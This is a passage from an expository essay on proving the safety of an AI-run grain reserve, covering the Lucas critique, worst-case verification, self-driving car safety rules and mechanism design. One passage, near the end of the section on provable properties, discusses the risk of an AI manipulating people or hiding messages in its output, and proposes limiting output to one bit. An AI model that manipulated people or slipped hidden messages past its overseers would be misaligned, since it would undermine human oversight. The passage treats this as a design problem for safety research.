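| 20, whatever the government does | 20 | 30 |
| 20 − g/3 | 10 | 45 |
| 20 − g/2, but never below 0 | 5 | 50 |

All three functions fit the past perfectly. Records of other public reserves narrow the range, but Kim and Zulauf's work on American wheat shows that such estimates differ widely. Officials, not an AI, also ran those reserves, and modellers need to know how traders would respond to the AI's rule for releasing grain as well as to the size of the stock.

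Testing policies on the public would supply the missing data, but only for the policies tested. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that collecting data this way could be very expensive or even unethical. To predict reactions to an untested policy, modellers must therefore assume that something about the reactions they have already observed will still hold.

### Working out reactions from people's goals

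Lucas wanted economists to model people's goals and constraints. The numbers that describe these are called "deep" parameters because they should stay the same when policy changes. Suppose grain costs $200 a tonne and storing a tonne for a year costs a trader $20, including interest. The trader will store grain only if they expect to sell it for more than $220 a tonne next year. If the AI credibly promises to sell as much grain as anyone wants next year at $210, the trader has no reason to store any. A modeller who knows the storage cost can work this out even if nobody has ever made such a promise.

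This works only if the parameters are stable. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, tested this on small models of the US economy from 1966 to 1997. In backward-looking models, the kind Lucas criticized, inflation and output depend on their own past values. In forward-looking models, which economists had derived from the decisions of rational households and firms, inflation and output depend on what people expect. The Federal Reserve changed its policy sharply in October 1979, so Estrella and Fuhrer checked whether each model's parameters were the same before and after. Each p-value below is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the parameters had not changed.

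| Model | p-value for the 1979 change | Correlation of predicted with actual inflation after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Forward-looking | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | −0.90 |
| Forward-looking, with persistent shocks | 0.0015 | 0.64 |

The models designed to survive a change of policy did worse than the ones Lucas had criticized. But the simple forward-looking model fitted the data badly even before 1979, and its instability came entirely from a shift in the average levels of inflation and output. Estrella and Fuhrer also found signs of a break in the backward-looking model in 1983, with a p-value of about 0.02, when they searched for the date at which its parameters were most likely to have changed.

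Later work questioned how much such tests can show. Jesper Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated economies in which the critique held by construction and found that a standard test often failed to detect it in realistically sized samples. Glenn Rudebusch (2005), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, argued that past changes in Federal Reserve policy had been too small to noticeably shift the backward-looking equations, even if people did look ahead. Estrella and Fuhrer had themselves allowed for this possibility and warned that a model that survived past changes may still fail under a future one. Handing a national food reserve to an AI might well be a larger change than any in their data.

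Economists also disagree about which parameters are deep. Goutsmedt and colleagues note that critics still fault standard features of modern forward-looking models, such as the Calvo rule, for assuming too much stability. Under that rule, each firm has a fixed chance of being able to change its prices in any quarter, but real firms would presumably revise their prices more often if inflation rose to 50 per cent. The trader's storage cost could also change, because warehouses might lower their rents once a public reserve took their customers.

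A theory of people's goals can still rule out absurd reactions and show which facts to measure, but it cannot by itself provide the accuracy that a one-in-a-hundred limit on shortages requires.

### Combining past surprises

Governments and central banks sometimes depart from their usual behaviour, and economists can measure what happens next. *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) shows how to combine these measurements to predict the effects of a new rule without a detailed theory of people's goals.

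In this invented example, a rise in oil prices will push inflation up by 4 points this quarter and 2 points next quarter. Under its current rule, the central bank raises its interest rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation, so by 6 points and then 3. It is considering a stricter rule of 2 points for each point of inflation.

Economists have already measured the effects of two kinds of interest-rate surprise. An unexpected one-point rise this quarter lowers this quarter's inflation by half a point. News that next quarter's rate will be one point higher lowers inflation by half a point in both quarters, because firms start to react as soon as they hear it. The economists need to find how much of each surprise would make the interest rate exactly twice inflation in both quarters. Solving two equations with two unknowns gives 0.75 of the first surprise and 0.5 of the second.

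| | Inflation, this quarter | Inflation, next quarter | Interest rate, this quarter | Interest rate, next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Effect of the immediate rise | −0.375 | 0 | +0.75 | 0 |
| Effect of the news | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Stricter rule | 3.375 | 1.75 | 6.75 | 3.5 |

An older method, proposed by Christopher Sims and Tao Zha in 1995, uses a new immediate surprise in each quarter. In the example, it puts this quarter's inflation too high, at 3.5 points, because it assumes that firms don't see next quarter's rise coming, though they would if the rule really changed. McKay and Wolf announce everything at the start, so people expect the new rule as well as experience it. This is how their method avoids the Lucas critique.

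Their proof needs two assumptions. The first is that effects are proportional, so that a surprise twice as large has exactly twice the effect, whatever state the economy is in. McKay and Wolf therefore recommend the method for comparing ways of smoothing out booms and slumps, but not for permanent changes such as a new inflation target. The second is that people care only about the path they expect the interest rate to follow, not why it follows that path. Many standard models satisfy this assumption, but it fails when the policymaker knows things the public doesn't, because people then treat each decision as a clue to what the policymaker knows.

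The exact result also requires a separate surprise for every future period, and economists have measured only a few. McKay and Wolf used two, a brief change in the interest rate and a gradual one. They could closely imitate several alternative rules with these, but not a rule that held the interest rate fixed.

An AI that takes over an existing grain reserve might partly fit this framework. If traders care only about how much grain they expect the reserve to release, records of surprise releases by human officials would still be informative. But traders may suspect that the AI has better harvest forecasts than they do. They might take a 1,000-tonne purchase by the AI as a warning of a bad harvest, even if they would have seen the same purchase by officials as routine. The second assumption would then fail. In the grain-reserve example, the first assumption is also doubtful, because going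 from no public reserve to 45 units is a large and permanent change. There would also be no past surprises to combine, because the government had never held any grain.

### Paying people to game a rule

Experiments can create the missing variation. Lenders in Kenya use machine learning on people's phone records to decide who should get a loan, and borrowers have learned to exploit this. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule and took $30,000 in a day. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) built an app that imitates such a lender and tested it on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented them from offering real loans, so they paid cash rewards instead.

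For the first few weeks, participants received either a flat payment, which showed how they normally used their phones, or a randomly chosen reward for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers used the changes in behaviour to estimate how hard each behaviour was to fake. They assumed that changing a behaviour by d units costs a person ½cd², where c is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. If a rule pays β per unit, the person gains βd − ½cd², which is largest when d = β/c. Their estimates of c imply that a payment of one cent per unit would lead a typical participant to send about 29 extra texts a week, but make only about two extra calls.

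The final stage tested rules that participants had not seen before. Each rule predicted a characteristic from several behaviours and paid people accordingly, for example by paying more to those predicted to have a high income. A standard rule was designed as if people would go on using their phones as before. A robust rule used the estimated costs to predict how far people would shift each behaviour, and its payments were set to be as accurate as possible after the shift.

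High earners in the sample tended to send fewer texts, so the standard rule for income deducted 0.395 cents per outgoing text. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents, because texts are easy to fake. Calls are harder to fake, and the robust rule lowered the payment for an outgoing call only from 0.625 to 0.542 cents.

Some participants knew only what the rule was meant to predict. Others saw the formula and had a calculator for working out their earnings. The errors below measure how far the rule's payments were from what they should have been, averaged over all the characteristics.

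| Rule | Typical error, formula hidden | Typical error, formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule made its errors 23 per cent larger. The disclosed robust rule was only 9.3 per cent worse than the hidden standard rule. The gap between the two disclosed rules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021), although for income alone the sample was too small to tell. The team used preliminary cost estimates and made a coding error that affected the rules until late January 2020, but found the corrected rules were very similar.

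The researchers used people's reactions to simpler rules to predict their reactions to untried ones, as a closed-loop model must. Kehrenberg and colleagues, surveying research on predictions that change behaviour, knew of no real-world dataset that recorded people's reactions across many deployed models, though the Kenyan data come close.

The final model of behaviour implied an error of $4.02 for the disclosed robust rule, close to the actual $4.13. For the disclosed standard rule it implied $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. People gamed the standard rule far less than the model implied. The robust rule was probably easier to predict because it relied less on behaviour that people could easily change, so a mistake about their reactions had less effect on the prediction. A designer who can choose such a rule doesn't need to know the response function so precisely.

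A national grain policy would be harder to study this way. Each Kenyan participant was paid separately, so one person's texting hardly affected another's reward. Grain traders share a market, so if half of them cut their stocks, the price changes for the rest. An experiment on 50 traders would not show this effect unless it covered a whole market. The Kenyan challenges also lasted only a week each. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that drivers may adjust to a navigation system within hours, while borrowers may take years to adjust to a new way of scoring loans.

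Reactions can also be large where officials apply the rule. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), cites research on Colombia, where local officials learned the formula used to decide who could receive benefits. The resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. An experiment that paid only households to change their answers would have missed this manipulation.

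### Asking simulated people

Asking people to predict how others would react would be cheaper than running an experiment, but their predictions can be inaccurate. In the Kenyan study, 171 people, including researchers and American online workers, predicted how Kenyans would change their phone use for money. Their predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the costs of changing phone use measured in the experiment.

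Even guesses this rough had some value. In simulations in the online appendix to Björkegren and colleagues (2026), the standard rule for income had an error of $3.88 after disclosure. A robust rule based on the guesses reduced the error to $3.64, and one based on the measured costs reduced it to $3.59. But the guesses brought no improvement for intelligence.

Language models can produce thousands of such guesses, each from the point of view of a different imagined person. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it answer survey questions as each of them. It matched their answers 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. In the same year, Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United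 States. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. It did just as well on experiments that had not been published when it was trained, so its accuracy didn't come simply from having seen the results in training.

A larger test of individual people was less encouraging. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) gave language models detailed information about real people, then compared each person's answers with those of their simulated twin in 19 new studies. The correlation averaged only about 0.2. Errors about individuals can still cancel out in a total, but perhaps not if thousands of simulated traders all run on one language model and share its mistakes.

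Newer models may simulate people better than the ones in these studies. But none of the three studies tested how people would adjust over months to an untried public policy. Answering a survey is also quite different from making a real decision, such as whether to sell a warehouse full of grain.

Researchers could run a more relevant test by recording a simulation's forecast before a government changes its reserve policy and comparing it with what traders then do. Success in many such cases would be good evidence that the method works for policies run by people. It would be weaker evidence for a policy run by an AI, because the text that language models learn from contains few examples of people living under such a policy.

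### When each side predicts the other

Some reactions may be impossible to predict even with unlimited data. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Dean Foster and Peyton Young studied games like matching pennies, in which two players repeatedly show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Foster and Young also changed each player's winnings by small random amounts that only that player knew.

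They proved that perfectly rational players cannot both learn to predict each other in such a game, whatever method of learning they use. In the game's only equilibrium, both players choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other player exactly indifferent between heads and tails. A rational player has a reason to randomize only when exactly indifferent, so a player who thinks the opponent is even slightly more likely to show heads will always make the better choice. The opponent can then learn to exploit that choice by playing differently, which makes the first player's prediction wrong. Because the winnings are private, the players cannot settle on exactly the right probabilities, and their predictions stay far from the truth for some positive fraction of the time.

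The result depends on perfect rationality. In 2003 Foster and Young showed that players who are only nearly rational, and who drop a theory about their opponent when it fits recent play badly, can stay close to an equilibrium most of the time. The players' interests also matter. If an AI wants to release grain whenever speculators are hoarding, and the speculators want to hoard only when it won't, each side gains by outguessing the other, much as in matching pennies. But a miller who wants steady supplies has no reason to outwit the AI, and the AI can help the miller by being predictable.

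A safety proof about total stocks also requires much less than predicting every move. The speculators might be unpredictable from week to week even if their combined stock stays between 5 and 10 units all year.

Mutual prediction can also lead to a regress, because the AI has to model the traders' model of the AI. A fixed point ends the regress in theory, but real traders may stop reasoning long before they reach it. In 1995 the economist Rosemarie Nagel tested how far people reason with a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If everyone follows the reasoning to its end, they all choose 0, but the average first choice in her experiment was about 37, as if most people had reasoned only one or two steps ahead.

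Modellers could measure how many steps ahead grain traders usually think and put that number into the response function, but the number might change. Players in Nagel's game moved towards 0 as they repeated it, and traders with AI advisers of their own might reason further ahead than they do now. *Collective motion of predictive swarms* hints at what could follow, using a simulation of simple agents competing for a resource. When the agents acted on predictions even slightly further into the future, they became unlikely to settle into a stable pattern. Agents that predicted well did better than simple ones while they were rare, but got less of the resource when competing with many others like themselves.

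## Can safety be proved for every way people might react?

Unlike a closed-loop model, the second reply to the Lucas critique doesn't need a forecast of how people will react. The modellers list every reaction they consider possible, and the verifier has to show that the policy is safe under each one.

### Sets instead of forecasts

Computer scientists call this kind of modelling *nondeterminism*. A probabilistic model might give a grain trader a 70 per cent chance of selling this month. A nondeterministic model allows the trader to sell or hold without assigning a probability to either, so the proof must cover both. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way because the model stays readable. An auditor can understand the claim "private stocks are never below zero" much more easily than a neural network that predicts each trader's sales.

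Let S(π, b) mean that the specification holds when the AI follows policy π and people behave in way b. With a closed-loop model, the verifier proves S(π, R(π)), so somebody has to know the response function R. With a nondeterministic model, the verifier proves

for all b in B, S(π, b),

where B is the set of possible reactions. A safety property that holds for every reaction in B is *response-robust*. As long as the real reaction R(π) is somewhere in B, nobody needs to know which member of B it is.

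One model can combine both kinds of uncertainty. Modellers can give harvests probabilities, because harvests have long records, and use a set of possible private stocks for the traders. The verifier then calculates the risk of shortage for each stock in the set and compares the highest risk with the 1 per cent limit.

Modellers who know a little more can use a set of probability distributions. In the grain-reserve example, suppose the public reserve is 45 units. Experts agree only that, whatever the harvest, the traders will hold 5 units with a probability between 60 and 95 per cent and will otherwise hold nothing. The risk of shortage is 1 per cent if they hold 5 units and 2 per cent if they hold none. The verifier uses the least favourable probability, 60 per cent, calculates a risk of 1.4 per cent, and rejects the policy.

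The guarantee carries over to the real world only if the model is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning it allows every behaviour that can really occur, and perhaps some that cannot. Dalrymple and colleagues define this formally for models that simplify reality. Suppose the real state of the world includes the grain in every private warehouse, but the model records only the total. For the model to be sound, the real total a month from now must be one of the totals it allows, given today's total. Engineers can sometimes use the laws of physics to prove that a model of a machine is sound. Whether a model of people is sound is usually a matter of judgement, and one overlooked reaction can make that judgement wrong.

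### The grain reserve in the worst case

Traders might react to a public reserve in many ways, but their stocks cannot fall below zero. The modellers can therefore let B contain every level of private stock from zero upwards. In the worst case the traders hold nothing, and a public reserve of 50 units is enough even then.

| What the model assumes about the traders' stock | Public reserve needed |
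|---|---|
| Exactly 20 units, as before the AI | 30 |
| 20 − g/3 units, where g is the public reserve | 45 |
| At least 3 units, whatever the government does | 47 |
| At least 0 units | 50 |

The worst-case proof requires the government to hold 5 more units than the closed-loop proof does, but it doesn't depend on an estimate of how fast traders cut their stocks as the public reserve grows. If traders gave up half a unit for each public unit, a reserve of 50 would still meet the limit but 45 would not. The extra reserve is small because the closed-loop model already has traders holding only 5 units, so the worst case is close to the likely one.

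Farmers may react too. High prices during shortages used to reward anyone who had planted extra. Once the AI releases grain in bad years, those prices no longer occur and farmers plant less. If this makes every year's shortfall 5 units larger, a reserve of 50 with no private stocks leaves a risk of 2 per cent, twice the limit. The set of reactions the verifier checked included everything the traders could do, but not the farmers' reaction, because the model treated the shortfalls as fixed.

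The modellers could add the farmers to the set, but then they would need a limit on how little farmers might plant. The only limit that requires no forecast is zero. If the country consumes 300 units a year and cannot count on imports, the government would have to store about 300 units to be safe if farmers planted nothing. A limit such as "farmers will cut planting by at most a tenth" would allow a much smaller reserve, but someone would have to estimate that limit, and the estimate could be wrong for all the reasons R was hard to estimate.

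A policy that responds to what people do can reduce the cost. Officials can see how much farmers have planted months before the harvest, so the AI's rule could be to import one extra unit of grain for every unit the expected harvest falls. The proof would still cover every amount that farmers might plant, but the government would pay for extra grain only when they actually planted less. The rule would also depend on foreign sellers having grain to spare, so the proof would have to cover their reactions too.

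### What can a self-driving car promise?

Engineers who design self-driving cars have to choose such a set. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the fact that no car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. A car with other vehicles on every side cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. So if B contains everything that other drivers could physically do, every driving policy fails the specification "no collisions".

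The three authors, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, also argue against relying on simulators, for a reason close to Lucas's. Suppose a simulator predicts the crash rate of one driving policy almost perfectly. A new policy has a one-in-100-million chance of doing something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may leave out that confusion even though it was accurate about the old policy. Road tests have a similar weakness. Showing that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours of driving would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after changing the planning software.

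Mobileye's alternative is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules under which the car never causes a crash and can make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. One rule sets the following distance. It must be long enough for the car behind to stop in time, however hard the car in front brakes, up to a stated maximum. If both cars travel at speed v and the rear car does not accelerate before it brakes, the minimum distance is

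d = vρ + v²/(2b) − v²/(2B′),

where ρ is the rear car's response time, b is the braking it can guarantee, and B′ is the hardest braking allowed for the car in front.

If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and the rear car takes half a second to respond, it travels 10 metres before it brakes. If it then slows by 6 metres per second every second, it needs another 33.3 metres to stop. The front car, slowing by at most 8 metres per second every second, needs at least 25 metres to stop, so the gap must be at least 18.3 metres. If the set also allowed the front car to stop instantly, the gap would have to be 43.3 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to avoid such overly defensive driving because it would confuse other drivers and block traffic. They leave the values of the limits to discussion with regulators.

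RSS also leaves out some behaviour on purpose. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logical foundations of RSS, the safety proof assumes that other vehicles act responsibly. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a related method that works out everywhere other road users could go in the next moments without behaving in a way that would make them solely responsible for a crash. These methods can guarantee that the car will not cause a collision within the next second or two.

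### How people treat cautious cars

Whether drivers stay within such a set may depend on how the car drives. In 2018 Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to argue that if a self-driving car always yields, other road users, such as pedestrians waiting at the kerb, do best to go first every time. The survey by Liu and colleagues on bullying automated cars is consistent with his argument. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes an online experiment in which people took the right of way from a self-driving car in a simplified driving scenario. They did so again much less often when the car adapted its driving to punish them.

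Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used recordings made by Waymo's self-driving cars on roads in several American cities. They compared 706 cases in which a driver cut in front of the Waymo car with 3,172 in which a driver cut in front of a nearby human-driven vehicle.

| Gap when the driver cut in | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human-driven vehicle |
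|---|---|---|
| Median | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Share under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Share under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

The difference in medians was almost as large when the researchers compared cases at similar speeds. Some drivers may have been exploiting the car's caution, while others may have learned that it brakes reliably. The recordings are not enough to tell these explanations apart, though gaps under 5 metres were rare, which suggests that drivers were not generally reckless. Either way, a model fitted to how people treat human drivers mispredicts how they treat this car.

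Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that self-driving cars allow an extra buffer of at least 2 metres, about the size of the shift they measured. That would help if drivers kept behaving as they do now. But drivers who notice the extra room might cut in even more often, and the engineers would then need another correction.

People react to automated vehicles in different ways. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) reports on a driving study in which everyone who noticed that the automated vehicles behaved differently changed their own driving. Some became more careful, keeping a larger distance or letting the automated vehicles go first. A set of reactions that included only bullying would leave out these drivers. If a cautious driver and an automated car each wait for the other to go, they can block a junction.

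RSS's guarantee still holds when other drivers bully self-driving cars, because it covers only crashes for which the self-driving car would be to blame. If a driver cuts in 8 metres ahead of a self-driving car while both are travelling at 20 metres per second, the gap is less than half what RSS requires. The self-driving car must try to restore the gap, but if the other driver brakes hard straight away, the proof does not guarantee that it will avoid a crash. If bullying became more common, self-driving cars could be in more crashes even though every proof remained true. This is a reasonable guarantee for a manufacturer to make, but passengers also care about being hurt in crashes that are someone else's fault.

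### Are the provable bounds too weak to be useful?

A model that allows every outcome is always sound, but nobody can use it to prove anything useful. Researchers call a guarantee based on such a model *vacuous*, and they disagree about whether worst-case models of complicated domains can avoid giving vacuous guarantees.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool and works at Anthropic, is a prominent sceptic. In a talk given in a personal capacity, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argued that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather work on threat modelling, or working out directly what could go wrong and why.

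Ammann answered this and other objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing mainly that a bound can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly place a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Similarly, scientists could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a whole human body. They could check each protein in the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if no pair could let it in. This check would also reject some helpful gene therapies because it errs on the side of safety.

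In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations could be feasible without being vacuous, and asked for a demonstration project. Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of near-future AI in general to argue that it is important.

The complaint about scope is fair for people, since Ammann's own list of suitable uses leaves out problems in which individual actions do not average out. But the claim about vacuity is too broad. The 50-unit reserve is safe whatever the traders do with their own stocks, and this can be proved without assuming anything about their psychology. The farmers are better evidence for Hatfield-Dodds's view, since adding them makes the worst-case reserve six times as large.

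Totals are easier to bound than individual behaviour, partly because individual differences average out and partly because some totals have physical limits. Total private stocks, for example, cannot be negative or exceed the available storage space, even if every trader reacts in the same way. There is no comparable limit on what one depositor might believe after reading that a bank is in trouble.

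Modellers could also narrow the set of possible reactions by making assumptions about how people reason. In an earlier exchange, collected in *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that safety theorems could rest on broad assumptions about people, such as that they are approximately rational. That would rule out traders who burn their own grain. It might also rule out panics, in which case the guarantee would not apply during one.

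### Which properties can survive any reaction?

A simple test is to imagine the most awkward reaction that is physically possible and ask whether the AI could still keep its promise.

Limits on the AI's own conduct are the easiest to prove for every way people might react. Traders cannot make the AI break the rule "the AI never sells more than 2 units a week", because keeping it depends only on the AI and the equipment it controls. But such a rule does not guarantee a good outcome. In a severe shortage, 2 units a week might be far too little, and an AI that never sold any grain would also obey the rule. Designers therefore have to choose limits that prevent serious harm and still let the AI do its job.

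Physical bounds are also good candidates. If the government's warehouses hold 50 units of grain, the grain is there whatever traders believe. The guarantee can still fail through theft, fire or rot, but engineers and guards know a good deal about preventing those.

Reversibility can be proved in part for every way people might react. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier proves only that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system back to safety, not that everything the main AI does is safe. For the grain reserve, the verifier might check that the AI never sells more grain than the government could replace under import contracts it has already signed. The government could then rebuild the stock, but this would not bring back farmers who had sold their land because the reserve kept prices low.

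Price stability cannot be proved for every way people might react. If every household decided to buy two years' supply of flour, no reserve of a sensible size could hold the price down. Public welfare cannot be proved for every reaction either, because it depends on what people choose to do and on what they want. For properties like these, the proof has to leave out some reactions, and the modellers need evidence that those reactions will not happen.

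It is hard to prove that a message won't manipulate people, because that depends on what it does to their beliefs. Ammann suggests that it might help to limit the AI to problems that provably have only one correct solution, and to require it to prove that its answer is that solution. The AI can then only give the answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information, which leaves almost no room for hidden messages. A commenter on the post proposed a matching assumption about psychology, that people are safe from any attack of fewer than N bits, but admitted that nobody knows a good value for N. Even one bit may be too many in some settings, because a yes-or-no forecast of a bank run could start the run.

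In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple proposes specifying the absence of catastrophe and perhaps a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water, rather than everything people value. Clean water is easier to specify, because engineers can measure what leaves a treatment plant. The absence of catastrophe is harder, because some catastrophes, such as wars, are things people do. A proof might show that an AI never releases unsafe water from a plant on a shared river, but it could not cover every way the country downstream might respond to the AI's control of the river.

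## Which rules still work when people act strategically?

A proof that covers everything people might do can require a very large reserve, because it must cover even foolish actions. Designers can avoid preparing for every action if they can write rules that give each person one clearly best action. *Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that designs rules for people who will exploit them, as in auctions, elections and school admissions.

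### The second-price auction

In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

| Bid | Gain if the highest rival bid is 7 | Gain if the highest rival bid is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 (loses) | 0 (loses) |
| 10 | 3 (wins and pays 7) | 0 (loses) |
| 13 | 3 (wins and pays 7) | −2 (wins and pays 12) |

Bidding 10 is never worse than any other bid, whatever the rivals bid. The bidder's own bid affects whether they win, but the rivals' bids set the price. The bidder wants to win if that price is below 10 and lose if it is above 10, and a bid of 10 achieves both.

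A *dominant strategy* is a choice that is at least as good as any other, whatever the other participants do. A rule is *strategy-proof* if telling the truth is a dominant strategy for everyone. A first-price auction, in which the winner pays their own bid, is not strategy-proof. A bidder who values the item at 10 can't gain anything by bidding 10, so they have to guess how far below 10 they can bid and still win. Their bid depends on their beliefs about their rivals and can change when those beliefs change.

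The grain AI could run a second-price auction in reverse. Suppose it wants to pay one trader to keep 5 units of grain in a sealed warehouse until the next harvest. Each trader names a price, and the lowest bidder wins but is paid the second-lowest price. A trader whose cost is 10 does best to ask for 10. If the lowest rival price is 12, the trader gains 2, and if it is 7, the trader loses the auction and avoids storing the grain at a loss. The AI can predict that bid without knowing what the traders believe about one another.

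### Rules that do not depend on beliefs

In the 1980s the economist Robert Wilson criticized his colleagues for designing rules that worked only if everyone's beliefs about everyone else were common knowledge. He wanted rules that did not depend on such details. *Robust mechanism design* is the attempt to design such rules.

*Robust mechanism design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) works out what the demand implies. Each participant has a payoff type, such as the value they place on an item, and beliefs about other people's payoff types, other people's beliefs, and so on. A robust rule has to make honesty the best choice on average for each participant, whatever those beliefs are. Checking every possible set of beliefs would be hopeless, but a simpler condition, called *ex post* incentive compatibility, does not involve beliefs. It requires that nobody would regret being honest after learning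 everyone's payoff type, provided the others were honest too.

Bergemann and Morris prove that the two requirements are equivalent if the designer wants a single outcome for each combination of payoff types, or if the designer can use money payments without restriction. The equivalence can fail if, for example, the payments must add up to zero. When each person's value depends only on their own information, as in the auction above, the ex post condition is the same as strategy-proofness.

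A robust rule is like a response-robust safety property, except that it has to work for every set of beliefs instead of every reaction. A sound overapproximation allows for people's mistakes, but strategy-proofness can be used to predict behaviour only if people recognize the action that is best for them and take it. If they do, the prediction is much more precise, with one bid for each valuation instead of every possible bid.

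### What robust rules give up

Suppose nine committee members vote on a grain reserve. Four want a large reserve, three want a small one, and two want none but prefer small to large. If everyone votes honestly, the large reserve wins with four votes. If the two who want no reserve vote for a small one, the small reserve wins with five, so they gain by misreporting.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, shows that no ordinary voting rule avoids this problem. Suppose a rule picks one winner from the voters' rankings without using chance, voters may rank the options in any order, and at least three options can win. If the rule is strategy-proof, it is a dictatorship, meaning that one voter's favourite among those options always wins.

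The proof begins with a consequence of strategy-proofness. If option A wins, and one voter then changes their ranking but keeps every option that was below A below it, A must still win. If B won instead, a voter could gain by submitting a false ranking, which a strategy-proof rule does not allow. If the old ranking put B above A, a voter who sincerely held the old ranking would gain by submitting the new one. If the old ranking put B below A, the new one does too, so a voter who sincerely held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one.

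It follows that an option wins if everyone ranks it first. Suppose everyone ranks A first and B last, and then the voters move B to the top of their rankings one at a time. The winner is A at the start and B at the end, so one voter's change must have switched it. If there is a third option, further changes of this kind show that A wins whenever this voter ranks it first, even if everyone else ranks it last. By the same argument, every option has a voter who can force it to win. These voters must all be the same person, because otherwise two voters could force different options to win in the same election.

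Designers can avoid the theorem by dropping one of its assumptions. Majority voting is strategy-proof when there are only two options. So is drawing one ballot at random, though few governments would use it. Choosing the median of the reserve sizes that committee members ask for is also strategy-proof, if each member has an ideal size and likes other sizes less the further they are from it. If five members want 30, 40, 45, 50 and 60 units, the result is 45, and the member who wants 60 cannot raise it by asking for 100. The theorem does not apply to auctions because bidders all prefer to pay less, so they do not rank outcomes in just any order.

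Robust rules can also raise less money. Suppose two bidders' values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A second-price auction raises 33.3 on average. A seller who knows these odds can raise 41.7 by refusing to sell for less than 50. Honest bidding is still in the bidders' interest, but the seller now depends on a forecast. If the bidders' values never reach 50, the seller sells nothing. A simpler auction can also make up the lost revenue by attracting more participants, since a third bidder would raise the average to 50 without a minimum price.

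Some institutions have given up full robustness to gain efficiency. In *Too smart for their own good*, Rosenfeld and Hassidim (2020) describe how Israel's medical internship market moved from a truthful rule to a more efficient, "almost" truthful one.

### How Boston changed its school assignment

Boston moved in the opposite direction. Until 2005, the city assigned as many children as possible to their first-choice schools before considering second choices. A child who missed their first choice might therefore find their second choice already filled by children who had ranked it first. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) reports that the city, in its own guide, advised parents to consider less popular schools for a better chance of getting their "first choice". One parents' group recommended following a popular first choice with a less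 popular "safe" second choice.

Many families did not know this. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues call a school overdemanded if more children rank it first than it has seats. Ranking such a school second always wastes a choice. Of the 15,135 students they studied, 19 per cent ranked overdemanded schools first and second, and 27 per cent of those got no assignment. Only 63 of these unassigned students would have got a school on their list just by leaving out the wasted choice, but this was the one mistake the researchers could identify without knowing which schools families really preferred.

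In July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted to adopt *deferred acceptance*, which is strategy-proof for students. Each school provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. A school can drop a child it was holding if one with higher priority applies later, so a child loses nothing by trying for a popular school first. The committee was persuaded largely by concerns about fairness, since the old rule rewarded parents who knew how to apply strategically.

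Deferred acceptance can assign two students to schools they would both prefer to swap. Suppose North and South schools have one seat each. Ana prefers South but has top priority at North, and Ben prefers North but has top priority at South. Cal wants North and ranks above Ben there. Cal displaces Ben at North, Ben then displaces Ana at South, and Ana displaces Cal at North. Ana and Ben each end up at the school they like less. A rule called *top trading cycles* would let them swap and is also strategy-proof, but it would give Ben the North seat even though Cal has higher priority there.

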